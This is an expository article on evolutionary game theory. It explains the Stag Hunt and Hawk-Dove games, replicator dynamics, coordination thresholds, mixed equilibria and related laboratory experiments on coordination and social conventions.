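# The Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove Games under Evolutionary Selection: Thresholds, Bottlenecks and Mixed Equilibria

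## The two games and the equation for selection

The Stag Hunt and the Hawk-Dove game are two models in evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else does. Each game has two players, two possible behaviours (strategies) and a payoff for every combination. A player does best by matching the partner's behaviour in the Stag Hunt and by doing the opposite in the Hawk-Dove game.

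Game theory began as a theory of people who reason about each other. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who helped extend it to animals, later wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989) that "natural selection replaces reason". In this version, a payoff measures reproductive success, a strategy is an inherited habit, and no animal has to calculate anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* traces the idea to R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. When females outnumber males, a male can expect more grandchildren than a female can, and when males outnumber females, a female can expect more, so the ratio returns to even. The value of being male depends on how many others are male, just as the payoff to a strategy in both games depends on how many others play it.

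### A hunt and a fight

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. In the English text that Fordham University publishes, early humans hunting a deer all saw that each "must abide faithfully by his post". But any hunter who had a hare within reach chased it without scruple and cared very little that his companions lost the deer.

Rousseau does not say how many hunters there are or what the animals are worth. The philosopher Brian Skyrms turned the anecdote into a game in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004). He assumes that anyone can catch a hare whatever the others do, that nobody can catch a stag alone, and that a stag is worth much more than a hare. For two hunters, the mathematician Jacek Miękisz, in his lecture notes *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (2007), sets the value of a stag at 10, which the pair split,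 and the value of a hare at 3. The entries below are the row player's payoffs.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 5 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Nobody gains by deserting a partner who stays at his post, since deserting yields 3 and staying yields 5. The only reason to take the hare is doubt about whether the partner will stay. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If both row, they get where they want to go, but a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

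Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers furiously but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation for this restraint was that all-out fighting would injure too many animals and endanger the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) doubted this, because selection between whole groups works only in rather special circumstances, and looked for an advantage to the individual animal. They programmed five fighting strategies into a computer and ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings, with 60 points for winning and a loss of 100 for serious injury. "Hawk" always fought dangerously, while "Mouse" never did and fled from any opponent that did. Hawk averaged 80.0 against Mouse but lost an average of 19.5 against another Hawk. Mice could therefore invade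 a population of Hawks, since Mouse gained an average of 19.5 against Hawk, mostly from the time and energy it saved by leaving early.

The version now in textbooks keeps two strategies and renames the timid one Dove. (Maynard Smith recalled, in an interview for Web of Stories, that he invented the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War.) Two animals want a prize worth V. Two doves share it. A dove that meets a hawk retreats at once and gets nothing. Two hawks fight until one is hurt, and each is equally likely to take the prize V or to bear the injury cost C, so a hawk expects (V − C)/2 from meeting another. With V = 4 and C = 10 the payoffs are these:

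| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Play dove** | 2 | 0 |
| **Play hawk** | 4 | −3 |

A payoff of −3 means the animal loses 3 units from whatever fitness it had before the contest, not that it has a negative number of offspring. That baseline fitness cancels out of all the calculations below.

### What counts as cooperation

In both games, a cooperator earns *a* against a cooperator and *b* against a defector, while a defector earns *c* against a cooperator and *d* against a defector. In the Stag Hunt the cooperators are the stag hunters, and (a, b, c, d) = (5, 0, 3, 3). In the Hawk-Dove game the cooperators are the doves, and (a, b, c, d) = (2, 0, 4, −3). Two cooperators each earn more than two defectors in both games.

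Doves are standardly called cooperators, although a dove produces nothing and merely declines to fight. *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* (2026), for example, labels Dove the cooperative strategy and Hawk the cheater. The online tutorial EvoLudo notes that the names Hawk-Dove and Chicken (the economists' name for the same game) don't suggest cooperation, and it illustrates the game with a different story. A blizzard has stranded two drivers on either side of a snowdrift. Each can shovel or stay in the warm car, and if either one clears the road, both get home.

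Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, set out the payoffs. Getting home is worth B to each driver, and doing all the shovelling reduces a driver's payoff by K, where B is greater than K. If both shovel, each gets B − K/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets B − K and the other gets B. If neither shovels, both get 0. From best to worst, the payoffs are *c* (sitting idle while the other works), *a* (sharing the work), *b* (working alone) and *d* (staying stuck). The Hawk-Dove payoffs follow the same order, at 4, 2, 0 and −3.

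Adding 3 to all four Hawk-Dove payoffs turns (2, 0, 4, −3) into (5, 3, 7, 0), which is exactly the snowdrift game with B = 7 and K = 4. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes no comparison between strategies, so selection acts identically on the two games, a closer match than a shared ordering. The likeness depends on the shovelling being worth doing alone. If K rises above B (but stays below 2B), a lone shoveller is worse off than a driver who stays stuck, and the snowdrift game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defection is the better choice whatever the other player does.

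### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950, is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The Hawk-Dove game also has two, but in each of them one animal plays hawk and the other plays dove. Two animals drawn at random from the same population, with nothing to tell them apart, cannot arrange who plays which.

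Both games also have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A player using a mixed strategy picks each behaviour with a fixed probability. At a mixed equilibrium the two behaviours earn the same, so the player gains nothing by favouring either. In a population, the shares of the two types take the place of these probabilities, and at a mixed equilibrium both types are present and earn the same.

Nash's definition concerns a single player who considers a change. Biologists need to know whether a whole population can resist a few mutants, and for that Maynard Smith and Price defined the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS. A strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

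- I earns more against I than J earns against I; or
- the two earn the same against I, but I earns more against J than J earns against itself.

While mutants are rare, almost every opponent plays I, so the first comparison usually determines whether the mutants can spread. Encounters with mutants matter only when that comparison is a tie.

In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare and hunting stag are both evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs). A lone stag hunter among hare hunters earns 0 while the hare hunters earn 3, and a lone hare hunter among stag hunters earns 3 while the stag hunters earn 5. In the Hawk-Dove game, neither pure strategy is an ESS, because a hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2, and a dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks lose 3. The only ESS of this game is a mixture of hawk and dove.

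The tie-break affects a result in the paper that introduced it. One of the five programmed strategies was Retaliator, which fights conventionally unless attacked. Retaliators and Mice never escalate against each other, so each earns 29.0 whether it meets its own kind or the other. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy did better against it. It is not quite an ESS by the precise definition they gave on the next page, because nothing stops Mice from drifting in.

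### The replicator equation

A population at an ESS would stay there, but the definition does not describe how a population moves when it is elsewhere. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) supplied that rule, later named the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

The two-strategy version takes a few lines to derive. Let *x* be the share of cooperators. If players meet at random, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *x* and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the average payoffs to cooperators and defectors are

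f_C = ax + b(1 − x)  and  f_D = cx + d(1 − x).

Suppose that the number of individuals of each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff. The whole population then grows at the average rate, F = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. A share is one number divided by another, and its growth rate is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom. Writing x' for the rate of change of *x*,

x' = x(f_C − F).

Substituting for F gives f_C − F = (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and putting in the two payoffs gives

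**x' = x(1 − x)[(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].**

The factor x(1 − x) is never negative, so the sign of the square bracket sets the direction of change. The factor sets the speed, which approaches zero as either type becomes very rare. The bracket contains only differences between payoffs, so the animals' baseline fitness cancels out and the Snowdrift game can replace the Hawk-Dove game.

The derivation makes strong assumptions. The population is very large, so that chance averages out and *x* moves smoothly, meetings are random, with no tendency for like to meet like, and copying is exact. Taylor and Jonker imagined individuals that keep one strategy for life and pass it unchanged to their offspring, but they also allowed for individuals switching to whatever strategy is doing well. Miękisz models this switching as randomly chosen players imitating randomly chosen opponents. In that model,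 x(1 − x) is the chance that a cooperator is paired with a defector to imitate, and the payoff difference governs how readily imitation happens. The same equation can therefore describe the spread of genes over generations or of habits over weeks.

Because strategies are copied exactly, one that nobody uses can never appear, so x = 0 and x = 1 are always rest points, even where a single mutant would thrive. Under the equation, a population made up entirely of doves stays that way, although the first hawk to arrive would earn twice what they do. The important question is therefore whether a population returns to a rest point after a small disturbance. Taylor and Jonker noted that in games with two strategies, this kind of stability is equivalent to being an ESS. With three or more strategies, they are not always equivalent.

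### Four kinds of game

Only two numbers from the payoff table survive in the equation. The difference a − c is a cooperator's advantage when nearly everyone cooperates, and b − d is its advantage when nearly everyone defects. Each may be positive or negative, which makes four kinds of game, and *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) points out that these cover every possible outcome for a symmetric game with two strategies. (If one of the differences is exactly zero the game sits on a border between kinds. If both are, nothing moves.)

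In the diagrams below, the left end of the line is x = 0, where everyone defects, and the right end is x = 1, where everyone cooperates. Arrows show which way selection moves the population. A filled circle marks a stable point of rest and an open circle an unstable one.

| Game | a − c | b − d | Example (a, b, c, d) | From x = 0 to x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | − | − | (3, 0, 5, 1) | ● ← ← ← ← ← ○ |
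| Stag Hunt | + | − | (5, 0, 3, 3) | ● ← ← ← ○ → → ● |
| Hawk-Dove | − | + | (2, 0, 4, −3) | ○ → → → ● ← ← ○ |
| Harmony | + | + | (5, 4, 3, 3) | ○ → → → → → ● |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects can each cooperate by staying silent or testify against the other. The payoffs, taken from Miękisz, are years off the sentence. Testifying always earns more, so cooperation dies out from any starting mixture, although both suspects would have done better if both had stayed silent. The harmony example changes one entry in the Stag Hunt, so that a hunter who goes after stag alone earns 4 instead of 0. Cooperation then earns more whatever the partner does, and it takes over from any starting mixture that includes a few cooperators.

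Classifying games by signs alone is slightly looser than the names suggest. A Prisoner's Dilemma also requires *a* > *d*, so that universal defection is worse for everyone than universal cooperation. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) defines the Stag Hunt by the strict order *a* > *c* > *d* > *b*, so that a hare hunter does better when the partner hunts stag and leaves the hares alone. In the running example *c* and *d* are equal. Skyrms counts both versions as stag hunts, and the arrows point the same way in both.

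In the Prisoner's Dilemma and harmony the starting mixture hardly matters. The other two games each have a point of rest in the interior of the line, and with the running numbers the equations are

Stag Hunt: x' = x(1 − x)(5x − 3)

Hawk-Dove: x' = x(1 − x)(3 − 5x).

The two equations are the same except that the sign is reversed. Both have a rest point at x = 0.6, where the two strategies earn equal payoffs, and that mixture is a Nash equilibrium in both games. Nash's definition does not distinguish the two cases, which differ in how the population responds to a small disturbance. Suppose the share of cooperators rises by chance from 0.60 to 0.61. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag now earns 3.05 against 3 for hare, so stag hunters multiply and the population moves further from the interior point, which is unstable. In the Hawk-Dove game, doves now earn 1.22 and hawks 1.27, so hawks multiply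 and the share of doves falls back towards 0.6, which is a stable equilibrium.

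## Why cooperation stalls below a threshold in the Stag Hunt

### The threshold

The unstable rest point of the Stag Hunt is a threshold between the starting mixtures that end in all-hare and those that end in all-stag. It lies where the square bracket in the replicator equation equals zero, which means (a − c)x = (d − b)(1 − x), and solving for *x* gives

**x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).**

In the running example this is (3 − 0)/(5 − 0 − 3 + 3) = 0.6.

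Two losses determine the result: the d − b = 3 that a stag hunter loses when its partner goes after hare, and the a − c = 2 that a hare hunter loses when its partner goes after stag. The threshold is the disappointed stag hunter's loss as a share of both losses together, 3/(3 + 2). Miękisz writes the equation in a form that shows the threshold directly:

x' = (a − b − c + d) x(1 − x)(x − x*).

In a Stag Hunt the first factor is positive (here it is 5), so x rises when it is above x* and falls when it is below.

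If a lone stag hunter gets nothing and a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, the threshold is the value of a hare divided by one hunter's share of a stag. A more valuable stag therefore lowers the threshold. With a hare worth 3, raising each hunter's share from 5 to 30 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1. It never reaches zero, because a stag hunter surrounded by hare hunters still gets nothing. Chance can carry a small population over the threshold, and so can repeated mutation. Stag hunters who live in clusters also meet each other more often than they would under random mixing. But in the very large, randomly mixing population described by the replicator equation, stag hunters who start below the threshold always die out.

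### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In the running example, everyone would be better off if everyone hunted stag, yet 60% of the possible starting mixtures lead to all-hare. Two terms from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who published a general theory of choosing between equilibria in 1988, help distinguish these facts. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives everyone a higher payoff than the other does. Here that is all-stag, with a payoff of 5 against 3 for all-hare. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against a partner equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, stag earns 2.5 on average and hare earns 3, so all-hare is risk-dominant.

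Hare is risk-dominant whenever c + d is greater than a + b. Rearranging the formula for x* shows that this is the same condition as x* > 1/2, so the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin of attraction. Hauert and Miękisz (2018) note in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* that cooperation is risk-dominant as long as a hare is worth less than half of what a stag brings each hunter.

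The better outcome can have the smaller basin because payoff dominance compares *a* with *d*, while selection depends only on *a* − *c* and *b* − *d*. Suppose anyone who meets a stag hunter gains an extra 10. The payoffs become (15, 0, 13, 3), so all-stag now gives five times the payoff of all-hare. The threshold is still 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6, because hare hunters who meet stag hunters also gain the 10, which leaves *a* − *c* unchanged.

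Harsanyi and Selten asked what rational players should do, and they gave payoff dominance priority where it conflicted with risk dominance, though Harsanyi reversed this in 1995. Under the replicator equation, the starting mixture determines the outcome, so no such criterion is needed. The size of a basin therefore isn't the probability of ending up in it. All-hare would win 60% of the time only if every starting mixture were equally likely, and a population that has always hunted hare starts at x = 0, whatever the size of the basins.

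### Where the bottleneck is hardest

Between x = 0 and the threshold, selection reduces the share of stag hunters. This range is the bottleneck, because something other than selection has to increase their share for the population to reach the threshold. Which part of the range is hardest to cross depends on what causes that increase, as the running example shows.

| Share of stag hunters, x | Stag payoff minus hare payoff | Rate of change, x' |
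|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.95 | −0.029 |
| 0.10 | −2.50 | −0.225 |
| 0.24 | −1.80 | −0.328 |
| 0.40 | −1.00 | −0.240 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.125 |
| 0.59 | −0.05 | −0.012 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

A stag hunter's disadvantage is largest when almost everyone else hunts hare. The payoff gap is 5x − 3, so the first stag hunter earns 3 less than everyone else, while a stag hunter in an evenly divided population earns only 0.5 less than a hare hunter. Paying stag hunters to persist would therefore take more than 3 each at the start and almost nothing near the threshold.

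The share of stag hunters, x, falls fastest at about x = 0.24. As x rises from 0, the payoff gap narrows, which slows the decline, but the factor x(1 − x) grows, which speeds it up. The growth of x(1 − x) has the larger effect up to about x = 0.24, and the narrowing gap has the larger effect beyond it. Holding the share steady by bringing in stag hunters from outside would therefore require the largest supply at this point.

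Near the threshold at x = 0.6, the two strategies earn almost the same, so the population barely moves in either direction. A population that starts at 0.59 takes about 1.9 time units to fall to 0.5, then only 1.6 more to fall to 0.1. One that starts at 0.599, ten times closer to the threshold, takes 1.9 units longer. An observer might mistake such a population for a stable mixture of the two types.

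### When the low equilibrium vanishes

Suppose now that hare hunters also convert to stag hunting at a fixed rate *m*, whatever it pays, perhaps because someone teaches them. This adds m(1 − x) to the replicator equation, which becomes

x' = (1 − x)(5x² − 3x + m).

When *m* = 0, the rest points are 0, 0.6 and 1, with the threshold at 0.6. A small positive *m* raises the lowest rest point, where converts arrive as fast as selection removes them, and lowers the threshold. These two points are at 0.1 and 0.5 when *m* = 0.25, at 0.2 and 0.4 when *m* = 0.4, and meet at *x* = 0.3 when *m* = 0.45. When *m* is above 0.45, neither exists, and stag hunting takes over from any starting point, including zero.

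Selection removes stag hunters fastest at x = 0.24, but the meeting point is at x = 0.3 because the supply of converts shrinks as the number of hare hunters falls. The meeting point therefore depends on the loss of stag hunters per remaining hare hunter, x(3 − 5x), which peaks at 0.45 when x = 0.3.

Passing *m* = 0.45 removes the barrier, but a population still takes a long time to get through. If it starts with no stag hunters, it needs about 20 time units to reach a share of 90% when m = 0.46, and about 6 when m = 0.55. The reason is easier to see when the bracket is rewritten:

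5x² − 3x + m = 5(x − 0.3)² + (m − 0.45).

At x = 0.3 the squared term is zero, so the share grows only because *m* exceeds 0.45. With m = 0.46, the growth rate is 0.46 at the start but only 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 at x = 0.3, where conversion and selection nearly cancel. The population spends about 15 of its 20 time units between 0.2 and 0.4, near the equilibrium that disappears once *m* exceeds 0.45.

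The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the excess, m − 0.45. Multiplying the excess by ten makes the slowest speed ten times as great but also widens the slow stretch by a factor of √10, so the crossing time falls by a factor of only about √10, or 3.2. Treating 1 − x as constant at 0.7 near the slow point gives a crossing time of roughly π/(0.7√(5(m − 0.45))), which is about 200 for m = 0.4501, 20.1 for m = 0.46 and 6.3 for m = 0.55.

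Conversion has no lasting effect if it stops too early. At m = 0.46, the share of stag hunters is still just below 0.4 after 16 time units. If conversion ended then, selection would return the population to all-hare. A little over two units later the share passes 0.6, and from there stag hunting would spread without help.

### Competitors who are also partners

The figure of 0.6 depends on an assumption about how individuals are matched. When the replicator equation describes imitation, each individual plays against some random partners, then compares its payoff with a competitor's and may copy the competitor's strategy. The standard equation treats partners and competitors as separate draws from the population. Hauert and Miękisz analysed the case where the competitor is always one of the *k* partners.

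A comparison changes the population only when it pairs a stag hunter with a hare hunter. Under their rule, these two have also just played each other, so the stag hunter has had one certain failure. Its other k − 1 partners are random, and its average payoff is 5x(k − 1)/k, while the hare hunter still earns 3. The two are equal at

x* = 0.6 × k/(k − 1).

The threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.67 with ten partners and to 0.8 with four. With two it would be 1.2, which no population can reach, so hare hunting wins from every starting mixture that contains a hare hunter.

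The bonus of 10 for meeting a stag hunter made no difference before, but it now hinders stag hunting, because the hare hunter in the comparison is certain to have received it and the stag hunter is not. With payoffs (15, 0, 13, 3) and four partners, the threshold frequency is about 1.47, above the maximum of 1, so stag hunting cannot spread at all. Competitors usually meet when individuals interact only with their neighbours, but neighbours also form clusters, which help stag hunters.

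### Payoffs that arrive late

A stag may take longer than a hare to catch or to turn into offspring. *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (Miękisz and Bodnar, 2021) models a delay between play and the birth of offspring that depends on the parents' strategy. Payoffs are measured in births, and each individual dies at a rate of 1, so the average lifetime is one time unit.

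If both strategies have the same delay, the threshold stays at 0.6. If only stag hunters wait, it rises. Hare hunters have 3 births for every death, so at the threshold the population grows at a rate of 2. Stag hunters whose offspring arrive after a delay τ are reproducing on the basis of their numbers a time τ ago, when they were fewer by a factor of e^(−2τ). To keep up they need 5x e^(−2τ) = 3, which makes the threshold

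x* = 0.6e^(2τ).

A delay of a tenth of a lifetime moves the threshold to 0.73. At a delay of about 0.255 of a lifetime, the threshold reaches 1, and hare hunting then wins from any mixed start. A simpler formula that Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Vardanyan (2023) derived in *Small time delay approximation in replicator dynamics* gives a threshold of 0.75 for the shorter delay and a threshold of 1 at a delay of 0.2 of a lifetime.

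Delaying the hare hunters' offspring instead lowers the threshold, but never below 0.2. At that share, a stag hunter has 5 × 0.2 = 1 birth for each death, and below it stag hunters cannot replace themselves. Both effects of delay depend on a growing population. In a population of constant size, the past number of stag hunters at a steady share would equal the present number, so a delay would not reduce their births.

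### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Human players drop choices that earn them little, even though they do not inherit their strategies, so a threshold should also appear in repeated experiments. The best-known early test is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) describes the test in detail and interprets the game as a stag hunt with several levels of commitment.

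Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each player earned 20 cents more for every step in the group's lowest effort and 10 cents less for every step in their own. Everyone earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 while anyone else chose 1 earned $0.10. First choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the players had reached the lowest level.

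The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, and by the fifth round 96% chose it. The players had therefore probably not misunderstood the game. But when the cost came back, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose the highest. In two-player games with the same payoffs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds when partners stayed the same, but there was no clear trend when partners changed every round.

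Much of the contrast between pairs and groups of 16 can be explained by the chance that everyone else chooses 7. A player choosing only between 7 and 1 expects to earn more from 7 if that chance is above one half. In a pair, the partner must therefore be more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 16, all fifteen others must choose it, and if they choose independently, each must do so with a probability of more than 95%. The fixed pairs had a further advantage, because a player could choose 7 in one round to encourage the partner to choose it in the next.

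*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) compared three two-player games that had the same threshold but different losses from a wrong choice. In each game, 64 people were split into eight groups, and each group played 75 rounds. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual hare is worth 0 and mutual stag is worth 1, a lone stag hunter lost 0.36, 0.8 or 8 in the three games, and a player who hunted hare while the other hunted stag lost 0.09, 0.2 or 2. The first loss was always four times the second, so the threshold was 0.8 in every game.

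Under the replicator equation, changing the payoff lost by a mistake should alter how fast a population moves but not its direction. When the loss was larger, players were more likely to choose the best reply and more sensitive to what had happened in earlier rounds. They also chose hare more often, which a shared threshold alone does not explain, possibly because the hare payoff had also become steadier relative to the stag payoff. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* later varied the size of the loss and the relative riskiness of the strategies separately. Increasing the loss while holding relative riskiness constant had no effect on how often people chose each strategy, whereas changing relative riskiness had a large effect.

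The widest range of thresholds is in Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*. They first pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects in all. Where stag was risk-dominant most people were choosing it by the eighth round, but where hare was risk-dominant the stag share ranged from 0% to 100% between sessions. Most of those experiments had used similar thresholds, so the researchers designed a new one in which each person played sixteen stag hunts at once, with a new partner in each of fifteen rounds. Mutual stag always paid 90 points and mutual hare 60. The other two payoffs varied. These are seven of the sixteen games, with results from the 70 people whom the experimenters paid in money:

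| Lone stag hunter gets | Hare hunter gets against stag | Threshold x* | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 30 | 45 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 45 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 20 | 65 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 85 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

If the threshold x* governs behaviour, the share of stag choices should rise in games where it begins above x* and fall in games where it begins below. This happened in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, the share began less than 20 percentage points above the threshold but fell anyway. It rose in every game where it began further above. People thus seem to have needed a higher share of stag hunters to keep hunting stag than the payoffs alone required. These figures are averages over four sessions, though, and sessions of the same game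 could move in opposite directions. In the game with a threshold of 0.43, the stag share rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

Dal Bó and colleagues found little sign that fear of risk keeps people from cooperating. They paid a separate group in chances of winning a fixed $35 prize, which should remove any reason to prefer a safe payoff to a risky one of equal average value. By the last round, this group's choices did not differ significantly from those of the people paid in money.

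The setting mattered more. In the game with a threshold of 0.62, the closest of the sixteen to the running example, the stag share fell to 20%. When other subjects played that game by itself, with the same payoffs, more of them chose stag in the first round and the share rose to a high level. Experience with similar games can also help. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) found that people who played a series of related stag hunts settled on the payoff-dominant outcome once a convention had emerged. Groups with the same payoffs, and therefore the same threshold, can start on either side of it, depending on how many of their members initially expect others to hunt stag.

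### Committed minorities

Some people keep hunting stag however low their payoff. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many such people it takes to change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired group members at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Each partner earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name.

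The experimenters then had confederates in the group start using a different name and never give it up. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members (21% at most), an average of only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the ordinary members adopted it in every case. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

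The result led to the idea that 25% is a general tipping point, although Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the figure to be universal. The 25% counts only the confederates, who never stopped using the new name, so it corresponds to *m* in the conversion model rather than to x*. In that model, stag hunters took over from a starting share of zero once *m* was large enough to remove the low equilibrium. The two names paid the same, so the formula gives x* = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A person who knew how common each name was would switch only when more than half of the group, confederates included, used the new one.

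A committed quarter of a group can move the rest because each person sees only a small sample of the group. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which each person remembers the last few names that partners used and uses the most frequent one. The version that best fits the subjects' choices has a memory of about twelve names. When the new name makes up a quarter of all names in use, about one memory in seventy contains a majority of new names by chance. Those people switch, which makes the new name more common. When it reaches 30%, about one memory in twenty-six has such a majority. Below the tipping point, people who switch by chance revert as fast as others replace them. In a large population, once the committed share reaches about 24.2%, people switch faster than they revert,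 and the new name spreads to everyone.

Changing the memory length changes the tipping point but leaves x* at 0.5. With a memory of 100 names, samples that happen to favor the new name are rarer, and the committed group has to make up 40% of the population. If the new name has twice the payoff of the old one, x* falls to one third, but a committed group of less than 10% is enough in the model.

Simulations by Centola and colleagues show a delay similar to the slow crossing at m = 0.46. After 45 rounds, the average length of their trials, committed groups of 25% to 30% had not always won everyone over, but after 100 rounds nearly all of them had. A short experiment can therefore record a failure when the convention would have changed with more rounds.

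## Why hawks and doves settle into a stable mixture

### The break-even share of hawks

Playing hawk yields a higher payoff the rarer it is, unlike hunting stag, which yields a higher payoff as it becomes more common. The Hawk-Dove game therefore has no threshold, and any population that contains both types moves towards the same proportions.

To find those proportions, compare what an animal would earn as a hawk with what it would earn as a dove. Against a dove, a hawk takes the whole prize instead of half, a gain of V/2. Against a hawk, it wins half its fights instead of retreating from all of them, which is also worth V/2 on average. Playing hawk therefore brings in an extra V/2 whoever the opponent is. The drawback is injury, which costs each animal C/2 on average when two hawks fight. Since a share *h* of opponents are hawks,

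hawk's payoff − dove's payoff = V/2 − hC/2 = (V − Ch)/2.

The two behaviours earn the same when

**h* = V/C,**

the result that Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) derived in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. In the running example it is 4/10 = 0.4, which leaves the 60% of doves found earlier.

| Share of hawks, h | Dove earns | Hawk earns | Hawk minus dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
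| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −2.3 | −2.5 |

Each additional percentage point of hawks in the population lowers a dove's average payoff by 0.02 and a hawk's by 0.07. When 20% of the population are hawks, most of their opponents give way and they earn 1.0 more than doves, so their share rises. When 60% are hawks, they mostly meet each other, and their injuries outweigh their winnings. Doves win little, but they still earn 1.0 more than hawks, so the share of hawks falls.

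The replicator equation for the share of hawks, h, is h' = h(1 − h)(2 − 5h). A population that starts with 1% hawks comes within one percentage point of the equilibrium in about 4.7 time units, and one that starts with 99% takes about 4.3. Close to the equilibrium, the remaining gap halves every 0.58 time units. The share of hawks never overshoots the equilibrium under this equation, but chance can still eliminate either type in a small population.

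A stable mixture requires the harm from an injury, C, to exceed the value of the prize, V. If V is greater than C, then V − Ch is positive for every possible *h*, and hawks take over. With V = 12 and C = 10, a hawk expects to gain 1 from fighting another hawk, while a dove that retreats gets 0. The payoffs (a, b, c, d) are then (6, 0, 12, 1), which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If V equals C, hawks and doves do equally well against a hawk, but a hawk does better against a dove than another dove does, so hawk is still an ESS.

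### What the mixture costs

Every contest awards the prize once, so the average animal gains V/2 before injuries. Two hawks meet in a fraction h² of contests, and their fight costs them C between them. The average payoff is therefore (V − Ch²)/2, which at the equilibrium becomes

(V/2)(1 − V/C) = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

If all the animals were doves, they would earn 2 each, which is more than they average in the stable mixture. Hauert (2004) points out in *Well-mixed populations* that this shortfall makes cooperation a paradox in the Hawk-Dove game, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though cooperators survive in the Hawk-Dove game.

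Selection does not maximise the average payoff, because an animal's own payoff does not include the losses its behaviour causes its opponents. Suppose that 10% of a population are hawks and one dove becomes a hawk. Its average payoff rises by 1.5. A dove that meets it now loses its half of the prize, worth 2, and a hawk that meets it loses 7, because it gets a fight instead of an uncontested prize. The average loss to an opponent is 2.5, so the population is worse off. Selection still favours the new hawk, because it meets hawks and doves in proportion to their numbers, and the losses it causes them do not reduce its own advantage over doves.

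A larger prize can therefore lower the average payoff, and a higher cost of injury can raise it. Doubling the prize to 8 doubles the share of hawks to 0.8 and cuts the average payoff from 1.2 to 0.8. Doubling the cost of injury to 20, with the prize back at 4, halves the share of hawks to 0.2 and raises the average payoff to 1.6, because fights become a quarter as common while each injury is only twice as bad.

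### Pure types and animals that mix

A population can play hawk 40% of the time in several ways. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish a genetically varied population, in which 40% of the animals always play hawk, from a uniform one, in which every animal plays hawk in 40% of its contests. *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide* (2017) adds that a population can combine the two. If one animal in five always plays hawk and the rest play hawk in a quarter of their contests, the population still plays hawk 40% of the time.

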